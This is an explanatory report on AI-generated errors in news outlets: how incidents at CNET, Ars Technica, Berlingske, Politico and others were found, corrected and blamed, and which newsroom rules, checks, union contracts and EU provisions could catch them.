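People named in an article find mistakes in it, and so do other people. The table shows who found the error in ten incidents and what the outlet did next. Most of the details come from Tobitt.

| Outlet | Who found the error | Time since publication | What the outlet did to the text | Review of other work | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
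| CNET, January 2023 | Futurism | Under three months | Corrected 41 articles | All 77 AI articles | No named person; CNET paused the trial |
| Harper's Bazaar Netherlands, January 2025 | A novelist on its list | Not known | Took the page down, then replaced it without a note | Not known | Not known; the publisher spoke of "appropriate measures" |
| Chicago Sun-Times, May 2025 | A book blogger | One day | Removed the section from its digital edition | Not known | The freelancer, whom King Features dropped |
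| Business Insider, August 2025 | Press Gazette | Four months | Removed two essays | Yes; removed 36 more | No named employee |
| Ars Technica, February 2026 | Readers | Hours | Removed the article and published a separate note | "Recent work"; found nothing more | The reporter, who lost his job |
| Vandermeersch's newsletter, March 2026 | A journalist at NRC | Up to five months | Vandermeersch published an admission | NRC found false quotations in 15 of 53 posts | Vandermeersch, whom Mediahuis suspended |
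| The New York Times, April 2026 | A reader | One day | Replaced the quotation and added a note | Not known | The reporter, whom the note blamed |
| Mississippi Free Press, April 2026 | Its opinion editor | Under a month | Replaced the column with a note | Pulled three unpublished columns | The editor, who accepted the blame |
| Berlingske, May 2026 | Journalists at Information | Not known | Cut seven paragraphs and corrected two quotations | The journalist's articles since January | The journalist, whom the paper suspended until June |
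| Science, September 2026 | Staff who saw the real writer's warnings | Three months | Replaced the article with a note | Not known | The magazine, which is out of pocket by £1,000 |

Outsiders found the error in eight of these ten cases. This counts the NRC journalist as an outsider, although Mediahuis owned NRC and Vandermeersch held a Mediahuis fellowship. Staff at Science found the error themselves, but only because the real Caroline Williams had posted warnings about her impostor. Only the Mississippi Free Press found its error without outside help, after an invoice made its editor suspicious.

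Outsiders probably find fewer than eight in ten news errors in general. Errors that staff notice after publication, like those that editors catch before it, may leave no public record. Suppose staff find 40 errors in published articles and announce five of them, while outsiders find ten and make eight public. Outsiders would then account for eight of the 13 known cases (62%), although they found only a fifth of the errors.

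Outsiders also find some kinds of error more easily than others. Scott Shambaugh knew what he had written on his blog, and Williams knew that she had never written for Science. Berlingske's professors were invented, so there was nobody to complain, and they were discovered only because reporters at a rival paper went looking for them. A wrong figure in an explainer about savings accounts misrepresents nobody in particular, so it may go unnoticed until an unusually careful reader spots it.

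Errors are not always corrected quickly once they are found. A reader questioned the Poilievre quotation the day after The New York Times published it, but the paper took more than two weeks to correct it. Vandermeersch noticed late in 2025 that two of his posts contained AI-generated quotations, but did not correct them at the time. The Australian news site Crikey was much faster in March 2026, removing an article within about a day, after the AI professor Toby Walsh complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of it. Most readers of a news story probably see it in its first few days, so a correction two weeks later will miss most of them.

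### Harper's Bazaar Netherlands

The Dutch edition of the fashion magazine Harper's Bazaar published a list of the five best Dutch books of 2024. One was *Het Archief* ("The Archive"), by the novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss, who heard about the list from a friend. In *When Artificial Intelligence Tells Lies*, Heerma van Voss (2025) recalls that he did not recognise his plot in the magazine's summary, which described a young man who finds an archive of documents after his father's death and starts to uncover his father's secrets. In the novel, the father is alive throughout and the son never searches through such an archive.

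The other summaries were just as wrong. *De Bolle Gogh* ("The Chubby Gogh"), a biography of the film director Theo van Gogh, became the story of an overweight young painter called Joris. *Opstand* ("Rebellion"), Marijn Kruk's reporting on the rise of the far right, became a novel about a young woman who resists a future dictatorship. These read like guesses from the titles, as one would expect from a language model that knew little else about the books. Heerma van Voss complains that nobody at the magazine had bothered to read even the back covers.

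He wrote to the editors that he suspected AI and asked them to take the list down and publish a correction. The page disappeared before anyone replied. The managing editor later apologised for the "incorrect description" of the books, ignored his point about AI, and invited him to check a new summary of his novel. He saw this as a request for unpaid editing, and it would have covered only one of the five books.

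Heerma van Voss then asked ChatGPT about his own book and two others on the list, and got summaries almost identical to the published ones. This was good evidence that the published summaries came from ChatGPT, though he accepts that a writer can always deny using it. When he pressed the managing editor again, she answered that a colleague had been "careless in her research" and that "mistakes are also made in human work".

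About a week later she sent him the replacement, which covered the same five books with coherent summaries but did not mention the earlier version. The publisher admitted that AI had written the article, against its internal rules, only after the Dutch news organisation NOS contacted it.

The magazine had already replaced the false summaries by then, but the admission still mattered because it suggested the problem might go beyond one carelessly summarized list. The freelancer had published AI text without checking it, and may have done the same in some of the hundreds of other pieces they had written for the magazine. Anyone who believed the managing editor's explanation would have had little reason to check those pieces for AI errors.

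### The Washington Sun

The Washington Sun had to correct a larger number of articles within three months of its launch in September 2026. It opened with a newsroom of 110 people, including at least 28 former Washington Post journalists (Katz, 2026, *Washington Sun Launches With 28 Washington Post Veterans*), so inexperience is unlikely to explain the errors.

On 7 December the Washington Sun announced that "a number of recent stories" had broken its AI policy. It regards AI as useful for research and reporting but "prohibits its use in the actual writing or editing of stories". According to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*, the Sun took down some of the stories and updated others "to remove any suspected AI-generated content". It replaced at least one story with an editor's note. Haberler's *Washington Sun yapay zeka kuralını ihlal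 eden içerikleri kaldırdı, personel çıkardı* (2026), an agency report in Turkish, adds that the Sun dismissed staff linked to the violations.

The word "suspected" suggests that the Sun could not always tell which sentences AI had written. If so, its editors may have cut some sentences that people wrote and left in some that AI wrote.

Removing AI text from a story doesn't necessarily correct its errors. If the AI had misstated a budget figure and an editor reworded the sentence without correcting the figure, the story would comply with the policy and still be wrong. To rule that out, someone would have to check each updated story against its sources, as they would a new one.

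### What each kind of correction tells readers

An outlet that silently edits a story doesn't tell readers that anything was wrong. This does little harm when the edit deletes a leftover chatbot remark, which nobody would have mistaken for news. It was a worse choice for McClatchy, which removed the confused sentence about Eric Swalwell's accusers without a correction, because anyone who had believed the first version had no way of learning that the paper had withdrawn it.

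In the simplest kind of correction, a publication states what was wrong and what is right. The Washington Times, an American newspaper, explained in a correction to an August 2026 story that it had wrongly called a "maritime assist call" a distress call. The newspaper attaches corrections to the stories and also lists them on one page, so readers can find them without rechecking every article they have read.

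Politiken did almost the opposite when it corrected its fact box. It named the AI tools and the failed human check, but described the errors only as "incorrect information". A reader who remembered a prize the author never won would not learn from the correction that the prize was an error.

An editor's note has more room to explain what happened. In its note on Poilievre, The New York Times identified the AI summary and the check that the reporter should have made, but did not repeat the invented words or mention any review of the reporter's other work. It had no further comment when Columbia Journalism Review asked. The Times was more forthcoming about the freelance critic Alex Preston. In its note on his book review, it said that he denied using AI in his earlier reviews for the paper and that it had found no problems in them.

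Some outlets retract an article but keep its page, which helps anyone who follows an old link. The Mississippi Free Press left a note on the page saying the column "did not meet MFP's standards", but readers had to find the editor's separate explanation to learn about the AI and the false identity. Science's note was more informative because it disclosed both the impersonation and the two recycled quotations. However, readers can't tell which two quotations were recycled, and the article has been removed.

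Academic journals usually leave a retracted paper readable and mark it as retracted. News outlets could do the same if they struck out any invented quotations, which would otherwise keep misrepresenting real people.

Deleting an article entirely leaves the least record of the error. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* reports that Business Insider "quietly deleted" the suspect essays, although it replaced 19 author pages with editor's notes.

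Nota, a company that sells AI tools to publishers, ran 11 local news sites. Poynter found over 70 stories on them that used local journalists' reporting, writing or photographs without attribution, including some material from Nota's own clients. Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026) reports that all of the sites then went offline. This kept the copied stories from reaching more readers, but local reporters can now check whether Nota used their work only if somebody saved a copy.

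Outlets choose different remedies even for similar conduct. Between June and August 2026, four newspapers had to decide what to do about opinion pieces that outside contributors had produced with AI:

- The Financial Times kept a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann and added a note saying that AI had condensed his draft, against its rules.
- The Sydney Morning Herald removed an article by Cath Ellis, an academic who had given an AI assistant 40,000 words of her own material to work from.
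- The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung deleted one by Mario Voigt, premier of the German state of Thuringia. MediaPost's *Two Top German Newspapers Publish AI-Written Articles* (2026) notes that Mathias Döpfner, who runs the publisher Axel Springer, criticised the deletion.
- The Wall Street Journal kept and defended a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller.

If the facts in a column are sound, the Financial Times's approach gives readers the most, because they can still read the argument and decide for themselves whether the use of AI matters.

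### How far back to look

Wider searches have often turned up more errors. CNET began with one faulty explainer and ended up correcting 41 articles. At Business Insider, the number of affected essays rose from two to 38. NRC found false quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's posts, though he had noticed them in only two. But the Berlingske journalist's other articles contained only small errors unrelated to AI.

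A note that reports no further problems is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the number of articles checked. Ars Technica said it had reviewed "recent work". Suppose one in ten of a reporter's articles contains an invented quotation. Even a checker who never missed one would have a 35% chance of finding nothing in ten articles (0.9^10), but only about a 1.5% chance in 40. The method also matters, because a checker who doesn't open the sources could miss every invented quotation.

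### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern of blame when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to a complex system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the early blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them.

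The dismissals and suspensions in the table look like this at first, but the term applies only if the person had little control. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica and Marco Buscaglia, who compiled the summer reading list, both had a lot of control, since they chose their own tools and could easily have checked the results. Buscaglia called his mistake "a really stupid error on my part" in a Facebook post quoted by Fox 5 New York's *Newspaper's summer book list recommended nonexistent books*. He deserved some of the blame, but not all of it, since nobody who handled the list after him checked it either.

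Berlingske cut a section produced by an in-house tool that was supposed to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article. Tobitt reports that the earlier article was missing from the tool's input, so its output was made up. A better-designed tool would have stopped and prompted the journalist for the article. The journalist should still have checked the output, but whoever built or approved the tool made the error much more likely.

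At Nota, two part-time editors used the company's own tools to generate articles for all 11 sites, in English and Spanish. Elish's term describes the editors' position well if those tools brought in the copied material, because the editors would have had little chance of tracing it all, but not if they pasted in other people's stories themselves.

Journalists can also lose control in a less visible way. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. They argue that AI research tools influence which sources and viewpoints journalists come across before they write anything, and that whoever approves the finished story can't see what the tool left out. The journalist is still formally responsible. The study is about the range of views in the news rather than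 false statements, but a tool could leave out a denial or a correction in the same way.

Several editors have accepted blame, which is evidence that it does not always fall on the person working most directly with the AI. Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press wrote that "the mistake was mine". Les Perreaux of Policy Options regretted not verifying Daniel Robson's identity. After the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed Victoria Goldiee's article, its editor, Joshua King, apologised to readers and contacted the people quoted in it. But the writers in these cases were invented or had apparently deceived the editors, so there was no trusted colleague to hold responsible. A public apology is also much less serious for an editor than losing a job.

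Crikey is a stronger counterexample. Its contributor, Jo Tarnawsky, was a real person and a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister. She said she had used ChatGPT for proofreading and help with phrasing, which Crikey's rules forbid. The editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, acknowledged that Crikey had not sent Tarnawsky the rules before she submitted the article, and that it needed better ways to catch such problems before publication. Crikey still took down all four articles in her series.

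### What a byline promises

The opposing view is that a byline carries personal responsibility, whatever tools the writer used. The writer gets the credit for a good story and knows its sources best. If a faulty tool excused a false quotation, reporters would also have less reason to check their quotations, and those who did check would get no credit for it.

Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, a former editor-in-chief of the German daily Tagesspiegel, admitted using AI in columns for the paper and said, "I should have made that clear." Such admissions may be sincere, but they are weak evidence about what caused an error, since people who hope to save their jobs or reputations have good reason to sound contrite.

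A byline makes a writer responsible for a story only if the writer agrees to it. Kaitlin Durbin could not vouch for the Cleveland.com story that appeared under her name during her honeymoon. The Sacramento Bee reporters who withheld their bylines from AI stories were taking that responsibility seriously. Druckenmiller defended his AI-assisted column by saying, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." That is a fair defence of an opinion, but an invented quotation is still false when a reporter takes responsibility for it.

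The two views are compatible, because the Berlingske journalist can be fully responsible for failing to check while the paper is also responsible for a tool that invents experts when its input is missing. Suspending the journalist deals only with the first problem. Unless somebody fixes the tool, the next person who forgets to include the earlier article could get invented experts too.

Severe penalties can also make errors harder to find. Suppose a reporter discovers an invented quotation in an old story and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an outsider will notice it. If the reporter would be fired just as surely for admitting the error as for being caught, keeping quiet is much safer. An outlet that treated prompt admissions more leniently would probably learn of more errors, including some that no outsider would have reported.

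## The rules newsrooms adopted, and checks that could work

After an error, outlets often write new rules or remind staff of the old ones. Telling journalists to check AI output adds little when a similar instruction has just failed. A rule is more likely to work if it changes how the work is done, for example by making reporters copy every quotation from the original or by giving the editor the source.

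Many newspapers have no public rules to revise. Russell and colleagues looked for AI policies at 200 American newspapers that had each published an article their detector flagged, and found no public policy at 186. Some of the 186 probably have internal rules, but readers can't see those, and outside contributors may not have seen them either.

### Rules that followed an incident

Ars Technica already had a written AI policy when it published the false quotations in February 2026, according to an editor's note quoted by 404 Media. The rule the editor cited covered what the site published, and Benj Edwards had used AI only on his notes. In April, Ars banned its journalists from using AI to extract or summarise material attributed to a named source. Edwards would have known he was breaking this rule as soon as he opened his extraction tool, before ChatGPT had paraphrased anything. A ban on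 a specific act is easier to follow than an instruction to take care, because people rarely know in advance that they are about to be careless.

The ban helps the editor less, because an editor can't tell from a draft whether the reporter obeyed it. A quotation from a chatbot looks the same as one copied from a blog.

Two days after the Chicago Sun-Times printed its list of invented books, the paper's owner said it was updating its policies so that bought-in content would meet its own editorial standards, according to Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025). A spokesman later told Ragan that licensed content must state clearly where it comes from, must not look as if the newsroom had made it, and must go to a new standards team for review with newsroom editors.

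Labelling the pages would have told readers whom to blame, but the books would still have been false. The review is the important change, because nobody in the newsroom had looked at these sections before. It will use up some of the money the paper saves by buying pages. At ten minutes a page, a 64-page guide like "Heat Index" would take nearly 11 hours to check, and the reviewers would also need to look things up. Melissa Bell's long public apology for the guide needed a correction too, because she had named the wrong comics when describing what the paper buys from King Features.

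The Ottawa Citizen requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person, which helps catch invented writers. The rule would probably have stopped Daniel Robson, who refused a video call. But a real person can still make up interviews, so editors would still need to call the people quoted.

Editors can do some easier checks first. The Tyee's *AI Scam Story Pitches Newsrooms* (2026) describes the Canadian news site's check of three suspicious pitches. Only three of the ten "published works" in the writer's online portfolio linked to articles on media sites, and the phone number was a row of zeros. A more careful impostor would have fixed both, but a meeting is much harder to fake.

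The New York Times emailed rules on AI use to all its freelancers in May 2026. Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* includes the full text. Freelancers must not submit anything "generated, modified or enhanced by gen-A.I. tools", or anything they have put into such tools. They may use AI for "high-level brainstorming" if they don't enter their material, and they need written approval to use AI tools when reporting on them.

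These terms are so strict that a freelancer who wrote every word and then asked a chatbot to look for mistakes would break them. They clearly cover the book reviewer Alex Preston, whose AI tool had put another critic's sentences into his draft. But the email restated an existing policy and gave editors no new way to tell whether a freelancer had complied.

The Wren, a Canadian news outlet, gives its editors more evidence to check. Its *AI Policy* requires reporters to get permission from the outlet's leaders before using AI on a story. Reporters use company-owned AI accounts and an internal discussion channel, which leave a record of what they did. An editor who can open that record can quickly check a suspicious quotation. A reporter in a hurry could still use a personal account, as Edwards might have done if his employer's tool had refused a request.

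| Outlet and rule | Failure it addresses | What changes in the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica: no AI extraction or summaries of material attributed to a named source | Paraphrases that enter notes as quotations | The reporter must work from the source; the editor sees nothing new |
| Chicago Sun-Times: labels and a standards review for licensed content | Buyer and seller each rely on the other to check | Staff read the pages before printing |
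| Ottawa Citizen: new opinion writers meet a journalist | Invented writers | A journalist sees the person |
| The New York Times: reminder to freelancers | AI text from freelancers | Nothing; the policy already existed |
| The Wren: permission and company AI accounts | AI use that editors don't know about | Editors have a record to consult |

Other responses were closer to the Times's reminder. Business Insider told staff it had "bolstered our verification protocols" but did not publish them. The Local, which exposed Victoria Goldiee, promised readers that humans would research, write and edit its stories. The promise makes the rule clear to contributors, but the outlet still has to call sources to find out whether a human writer did the interviews.

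### When contributors use AI

Outlets disagree most about opinion pieces by real people who had AI help. Four outlets faced this in 2026 and responded quite differently. In their explanations, they discussed who had written the prose and mentioned no factual errors.

After readers complained in the comments that Ricardo Hausmann's Financial Times column on American tariffs was AI writing, the paper kept the column and added a note three days after publication. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article* prints the note in full. According to the note, AI had condensed a longer draft before the paper received it, although the FT's code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process". The paper did not explain why it kept the column, though presumably it accepted that the argument was Hausmann's. It could have checked this by comparing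 the column with the longer draft, since condensing a text can remove a qualification or change a claim, but it did not mention doing so.

The Sydney Morning Herald and its sister paper The Age removed an article by the academic Cath Ellis. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1512*, Ellis said she had used Microsoft's assistant Copilot to structure her own notes. The Herald replied that the article did not meet its standards on AI use and that nobody had told the paper that AI was used. Nine, which publishes both papers, lets writers use AI for research and ideas, but under its guidelines AI "will not be used to write stories for publication", as Information Age reports. Ellis's university considered her use of Copilot appropriate.

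Turning 40,000 words of notes into an article involves many decisions about what to include and in what order, so the Herald had good reason to call it writing. But Nine also says in its guidelines that it will clearly label any AI-generated material it publishes. This suggests that a label was a possible remedy here, one that would have let people still read the argument.

Crikey removed Jo Tarnawsky's four articles because its guidelines prohibit the use of AI, even for proofreading and help with phrasing, which is what she said she had wanted from ChatGPT. The editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that Crikey should have sent Tarnawsky the guidelines first, and said the site needed to be clearer with new contributors, "including where AI is used in a limited capacity".

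Sending writers the rules takes almost no effort, because an editor can put them in the email that commissions the article. It is also fairer, because a writer could easily think of a chatbot as a better spelling checker, and many publications would agree.

The Saturday Paper, another Australian publication, had run an article by Tarnawsky in February. It kept the article and added a note that she had made "limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus", which its publisher does not allow.

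The Wall Street Journal defended the investor Stanley Druckenmiller over his column criticising the US Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market, which readers had run through the AI detector Pangram (Fortune, 2026). Druckenmiller readily admitted using AI. "I write everything using AI now," he said in NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, but he denied that AI had written the whole column and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

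Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's editorial page, asked only whether a contributor's argument was their own and whether they had the standing to make it. He holds his own staff to a stricter rule: "No letting AI draft a column or editorial." In a column excerpted in Roush's *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2026), he argued that contributors are different because they aren't professional writers. Politicians and chief executives have long employed speechwriters, and he asked how using AI is different.

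One difference is that an editor can ask a speechwriter where a figure came from. A chatbot may also insert a false claim or another writer's sentences, as Preston found, and a contributor who cares only about the overall argument may not notice. A column with a sincere argument and an invented statistic would pass Gigot's test. The test also favours famous people, since an editor can't check an unknown writer's ideas against a decades-long record. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some of the Journal's reporters and their union worried about the precedent.

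Gigot also doubts that disclosure would work. According to To Vima's summary, he objects that editors would have to question every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot. The Washington Post has a simpler rule, which makes guest writers confirm that their work was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". But Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that the detector Pangram flagged 17 of the paper's guest articles as partly or wholly AI-written. Either some writers gave a false confirmation or the detector was wrong. The rule's wording is also arguably too broad, because a spelling checker could count as editing software.

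A more useful form would ask what the writer used AI for and which facts came from it. An editor could then check those facts first. Writers would have more reason to answer honestly if admitting to AI proofreading did not get their article rejected.

### Putting the source beside the claim

An editor can verify a draft much faster if the reporter supplies the evidence with it. The reporter attaches a source to each factual claim, giving the exact passage, page or time in the recording. The editor checks the claims against the sources and returns any claim that is unsourced or goes beyond its source.

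The passage matters more than the link. The Times reporter had a link to Poilievre's speech and still printed words he had not said.

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people caught far more false answers when they were given passages picked by a search program than when they were given an AI explanation. But the program searches with the words of the claim, so for a false claim it may find paragraphs that resemble the claim and miss the one that contradicts it. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people given retrieved passages worked faster but were more likely to miss important information.

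The participants in the experiment were not journalists, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about newsrooms. The time the check takes is easier to estimate. If an article has 20 claims, and each takes the reporter a minute to source and the editor 30 seconds to compare, the check adds half an hour of staff time. A reporter who attaches passages while writing will need less time, because the source is already open. Someone publishing 50 articles a day would not have time for the check.

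### Matching quotations automatically

Quotations suit automatic checking because the exact words should exist somewhere. A program can do it in these steps:

1. It finds every passage in quotation marks in the draft.
2. It ignores differences in spacing, capital letters and punctuation.
3. It searches for the same words in the transcripts and documents that the reporter has attached.
4. If it finds no exact match, it displays the closest passage and marks each difference.
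5. An editor decides whether to correct the quotation, ask the reporter or let it stand.

This is ordinary text comparison, so it needs no language model and can't hallucinate. At Ars Technica it would have found no match in Shambaugh's blog post. At Berlingske it would have shown that the economists' phrase about uncertainty was missing.

The program should display every difference, however small, rather than pass quotations above a similarity threshold. If an official says, "We will not close the library before the end of next year," a version without "not" matches 11 of the 12 words (92%) but reverses the meaning.

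The transcript must also come from a source other than the tool that supplied the quotation. The Times reporter's tool had returned its own summary in the form of a transcript, and the false quotation would have matched it exactly. Matching also cannot show that a quotation is fair in context, and it would work poorly for translated interviews, where the printed words never appear in the recording.

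Most of the ongoing work is reviewing false alarms. If a newsroom prints 250 quotations a day and 10% of the genuine ones differ slightly from an automatic transcript, editors will have about 25 to review. At two minutes each, that takes 50 minutes, compared with more than eight hours to check all 250 by hand.

### Limiting the load

Neither of these checks helps an editor who has no time to use it. A newsroom can base an editor's daily limit on how long verification takes. If checking an article takes 30 minutes and an editor has six hours a day for it, the limit is 12 articles. A limit in hours would be safer, since managers could stay within an article limit while assigning longer articles.

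The evidence for a limit comes mostly from research outside journalism, such as the cockpit experiments in which people missed more faults when they had other tasks to do. If an editor costs $50 an hour, half an hour of checking adds $25 to each article, which may be more than a cheap rewrite earns. Under a limit, a publisher that wants "more inventory", as McClatchy's managers did, would have to hire more editors or publish less.

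### What AI detectors can add

After its trouble with fake freelancers, the Toronto magazine The Grind added AI detection software to its checks. Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press, who had published a fake author's column, decided not to rely on such software because he considers it unreliable.

The better AI detectors rarely flag human writing as AI. Russell and colleagues cite an independent test in which Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. But Semafor reports research suggesting that some detectors are more likely to flag people who write in a second language, so the same few writers may be wrongly flagged repeatedly. Detectors also miss AI text. When Russell and colleagues used software to translate 300 English articles, Pangram's scores for how likely the articles were to be AI-written fell by 13% on average. And if a text mixes human and AI writing, a detector's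 result doesn't show whether the AI fixed the grammar or supplied the facts.

A detector doesn't measure accuracy either, though a newsroom could use it to decide what to check first. In the American newspaper study, about 52 of every 1,000 articles counted as AI-generated and 909 as human-written. If the error rates in the researchers' samples held for all these articles, about 21 of the 52 would contain a false claim, as would about 45 of the 909. Checking only the flagged articles would be efficient, but it would miss more than two-thirds of the articles with false claims in these two groups.

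### Whether anyone follows the rules

Most of the evidence from working newsrooms is editors' opinions of their own procedures. In CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish outlet Zetland, says of its AI policy, "I doubt anyone ever looks at it." He trusts the newsroom's culture and regular conversation more. Reuters requires annual AI training for everyone, and a committee led by its editor-in-chief reviews AI tools monthly and can shut them down.

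The news site Axios has its own editing assistant, Axiomizer, which suggests tighter sentences and corrects grammar. The standards team would like it to check facts too, but in the site's repeated tests it has missed errors and flagged correct statements as wrong, so Axios does not yet rely on it for fact-checking.

Reporters can at least learn from rules and training what their employer expects. The Wisconsin State Journal fired a journalist after a story included a business, its owner and a quotation that AI had made up. In Center for Journalism Ethics' *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* (2026), Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor who advises newsrooms, accepts that reporters should know the basics, but he calls blaming the journalist "the easy solution" when the organisation has no clear guidelines or training. The case led Isthmus, a local outlet in Madison,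 to write its own AI policy.

### Planting errors on purpose

A newsroom can measure what share of errors its editors catch by secretly inserting errors into drafts. Editors should know that tests take place, but not when. Someone outside the desk changes one detail in a draft that a fact-checker has already verified, and records the original. The editor then handles the draft as usual. The tester restores the original detail before publication, and the publishing system should block the draft until then so that the inserted error isn't published.

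Suppose the tester plants 40 errors over three months and editors catch 26, a catch rate of 65%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50% to 78% by the Wilson method. If editors caught 30 of 40 in the next three months, the rise to 75% could easily be luck. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points either way, the newsroom would need roughly 350 planted errors, which would take more than two years at this pace.

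Even a rough catch rate lets a newsroom estimate how many faulty drafts it published. Suppose editors also caught 52 real faulty drafts in those three months. At a 65% catch rate, there were about 80 in total, so about 28 reached readers. Across the full interval for the catch rate, the number published could be from about 15 to 52. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which the tester can only approximate by copying errors from past corrections.

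The type of error matters as much as the total. Half of the 40 errors might be visible in the draft, such as a weekday that doesn't match the date, and half might require checking a source, such as an altered quotation. If editors caught 19 of the 20 visible errors but seven of the 20 that required a source, they would be proofreading very well but rarely verifying anything. The newsroom could then introduce quotation matching and repeat the test to see whether editors caught more of the second type.

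If each draft takes 20 minutes to prepare and restore, planting 40 errors, one per draft, would take about 13 hours. Editors will probably raise more false alarms during the test, so the tester should count those too. Planting errors also makes them more common than usual, and people find common errors more easily, so the measured detection rate may be too high.

The results are a poor basis for judging individual editors. If eight editors each received five of the planted errors, an editor who catches 65% of errors in the long run would still have nearly a one-in-four chance of catching two or fewer.

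## When contracts and laws require human review

A newsroom that writes its own AI rules can also ignore or change them. Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, won a contract in 2024 that took this freedom away from management. Since August 2026, a law has given publishers in the European Union a reason to review AI text before they publish it.

### Politico's contract

The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its sister site E&E News, and belongs to the NewsGuild, a large American union of news workers. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the PEN Guild's contract requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would significantly change staff members' work or might cost them their jobs. Under the same contract, any AI used in newsgathering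 must meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

The union challenged two products. Politico used the first, Live Summaries, to cover the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and put the summaries near the top of its homepage without human editing. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and misattributed political actions. The union complained that Politico had quietly removed such errors, while the arbitrator found that it had not corrected them. Both can be true, because deleting an error doesn't tell readers they were misinformed.

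The other product, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. Subscribers to Politico Pro, a policy service, could use it to generate 500-word reports that cited the work of named Politico journalists. No editor reviewed the reports. Some contained the claim that Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law. Others described what nonexistent groups were lobbying for.

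Management argued that Report Builder sat "outside the newsroom". Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, relays Nieman Lab's account of the hearing that July. Deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply because product and engineering teams had built the tool and editorial staff didn't review its output. Asked whether he would publish some of its faulty reports on Politico's site, he answered that the information "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no". MediaPost quotes another reason: "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article."

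Schatz had a point, since nobody expects an editor to approve every page of archive search results. But Report Builder wrote new sentences under Politico's brand, and subscribers had little reason to care which department had built it. The argument is also partly circular, because it relies on the lack of editorial review to show that none was needed. If it had succeeded, a publisher could have avoided an oversight clause by giving the work to its engineers.

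The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025, finding that Politico had launched both products without the notice, bargaining or human oversight that the contract required. He wrote that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI used in this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that Politico's leaders told staff they respected the decision. After months of negotiation, the company agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

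A journalist who breaks a house rule usually has to be corrected and is penalized, but here the company had broken the rule, and it lost two products. The process was slow, though. The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, 15 months before the ruling, and Report Builder apparently stayed available until the settlement in 2026.

The ruling binds only Politico and its union. The arbitrator didn't have to decide how much checking counts as human oversight, because nobody had reviewed the output. He would have faced that question if Politico had paid someone to glance at each summary and approve it.

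### Why publishers resist the clause

More than two dozen NewsGuild contracts now cover AI, though not all require review. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* describes several. Staff at The New Republic may use generative AI as a "complementary tool" but not as the primary means of creating editorial work. The publisher Ziff Davis must label AI-generated content that appears in the same publication as union members' bylines. The New York Times's technology staff won a committee to discuss AI after an eight-day strike.

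Journalists at the Times are still trying to get a human oversight requirement into their contract. The paper's editorial principles already forbid using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. Yet Columbia Journalism Review reports that in April 2026 management deleted or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including one requiring human oversight of any use of AI. Managers said they needed flexibility because the technology is changing. An executive at the investigative outlet ProPublica, whose staff had gone on strike for a day partly over AI, made a similar argument against guarantees in a multiyear contract.

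This is a good reason not to write detailed rules about particular tools that could be out of date within months. It is a weaker reason to refuse a general duty of human review, since the Times already promises its readers such review and the promise would suit almost any tool. Under the contract, management could no longer drop or reinterpret that promise alone, and an arbitrator could decide whether the paper had kept it.

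Contracts protect readers unevenly, however. At McClatchy's Sacramento Bee, which has a union contract with AI provisions, reporters keep their names off stories made with the company's AI tool. At the chain's non-union Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, stories from the same tool carry the words "Reporting by" and the reporter's name. Readers also can't file a grievance, so they depend on the union to notice a problem and consider it worth the cost of arbitration.

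### The European rule: review the text or label it

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to "deployers", meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, such as a newspaper whose staff use AI to write. Deployers must disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

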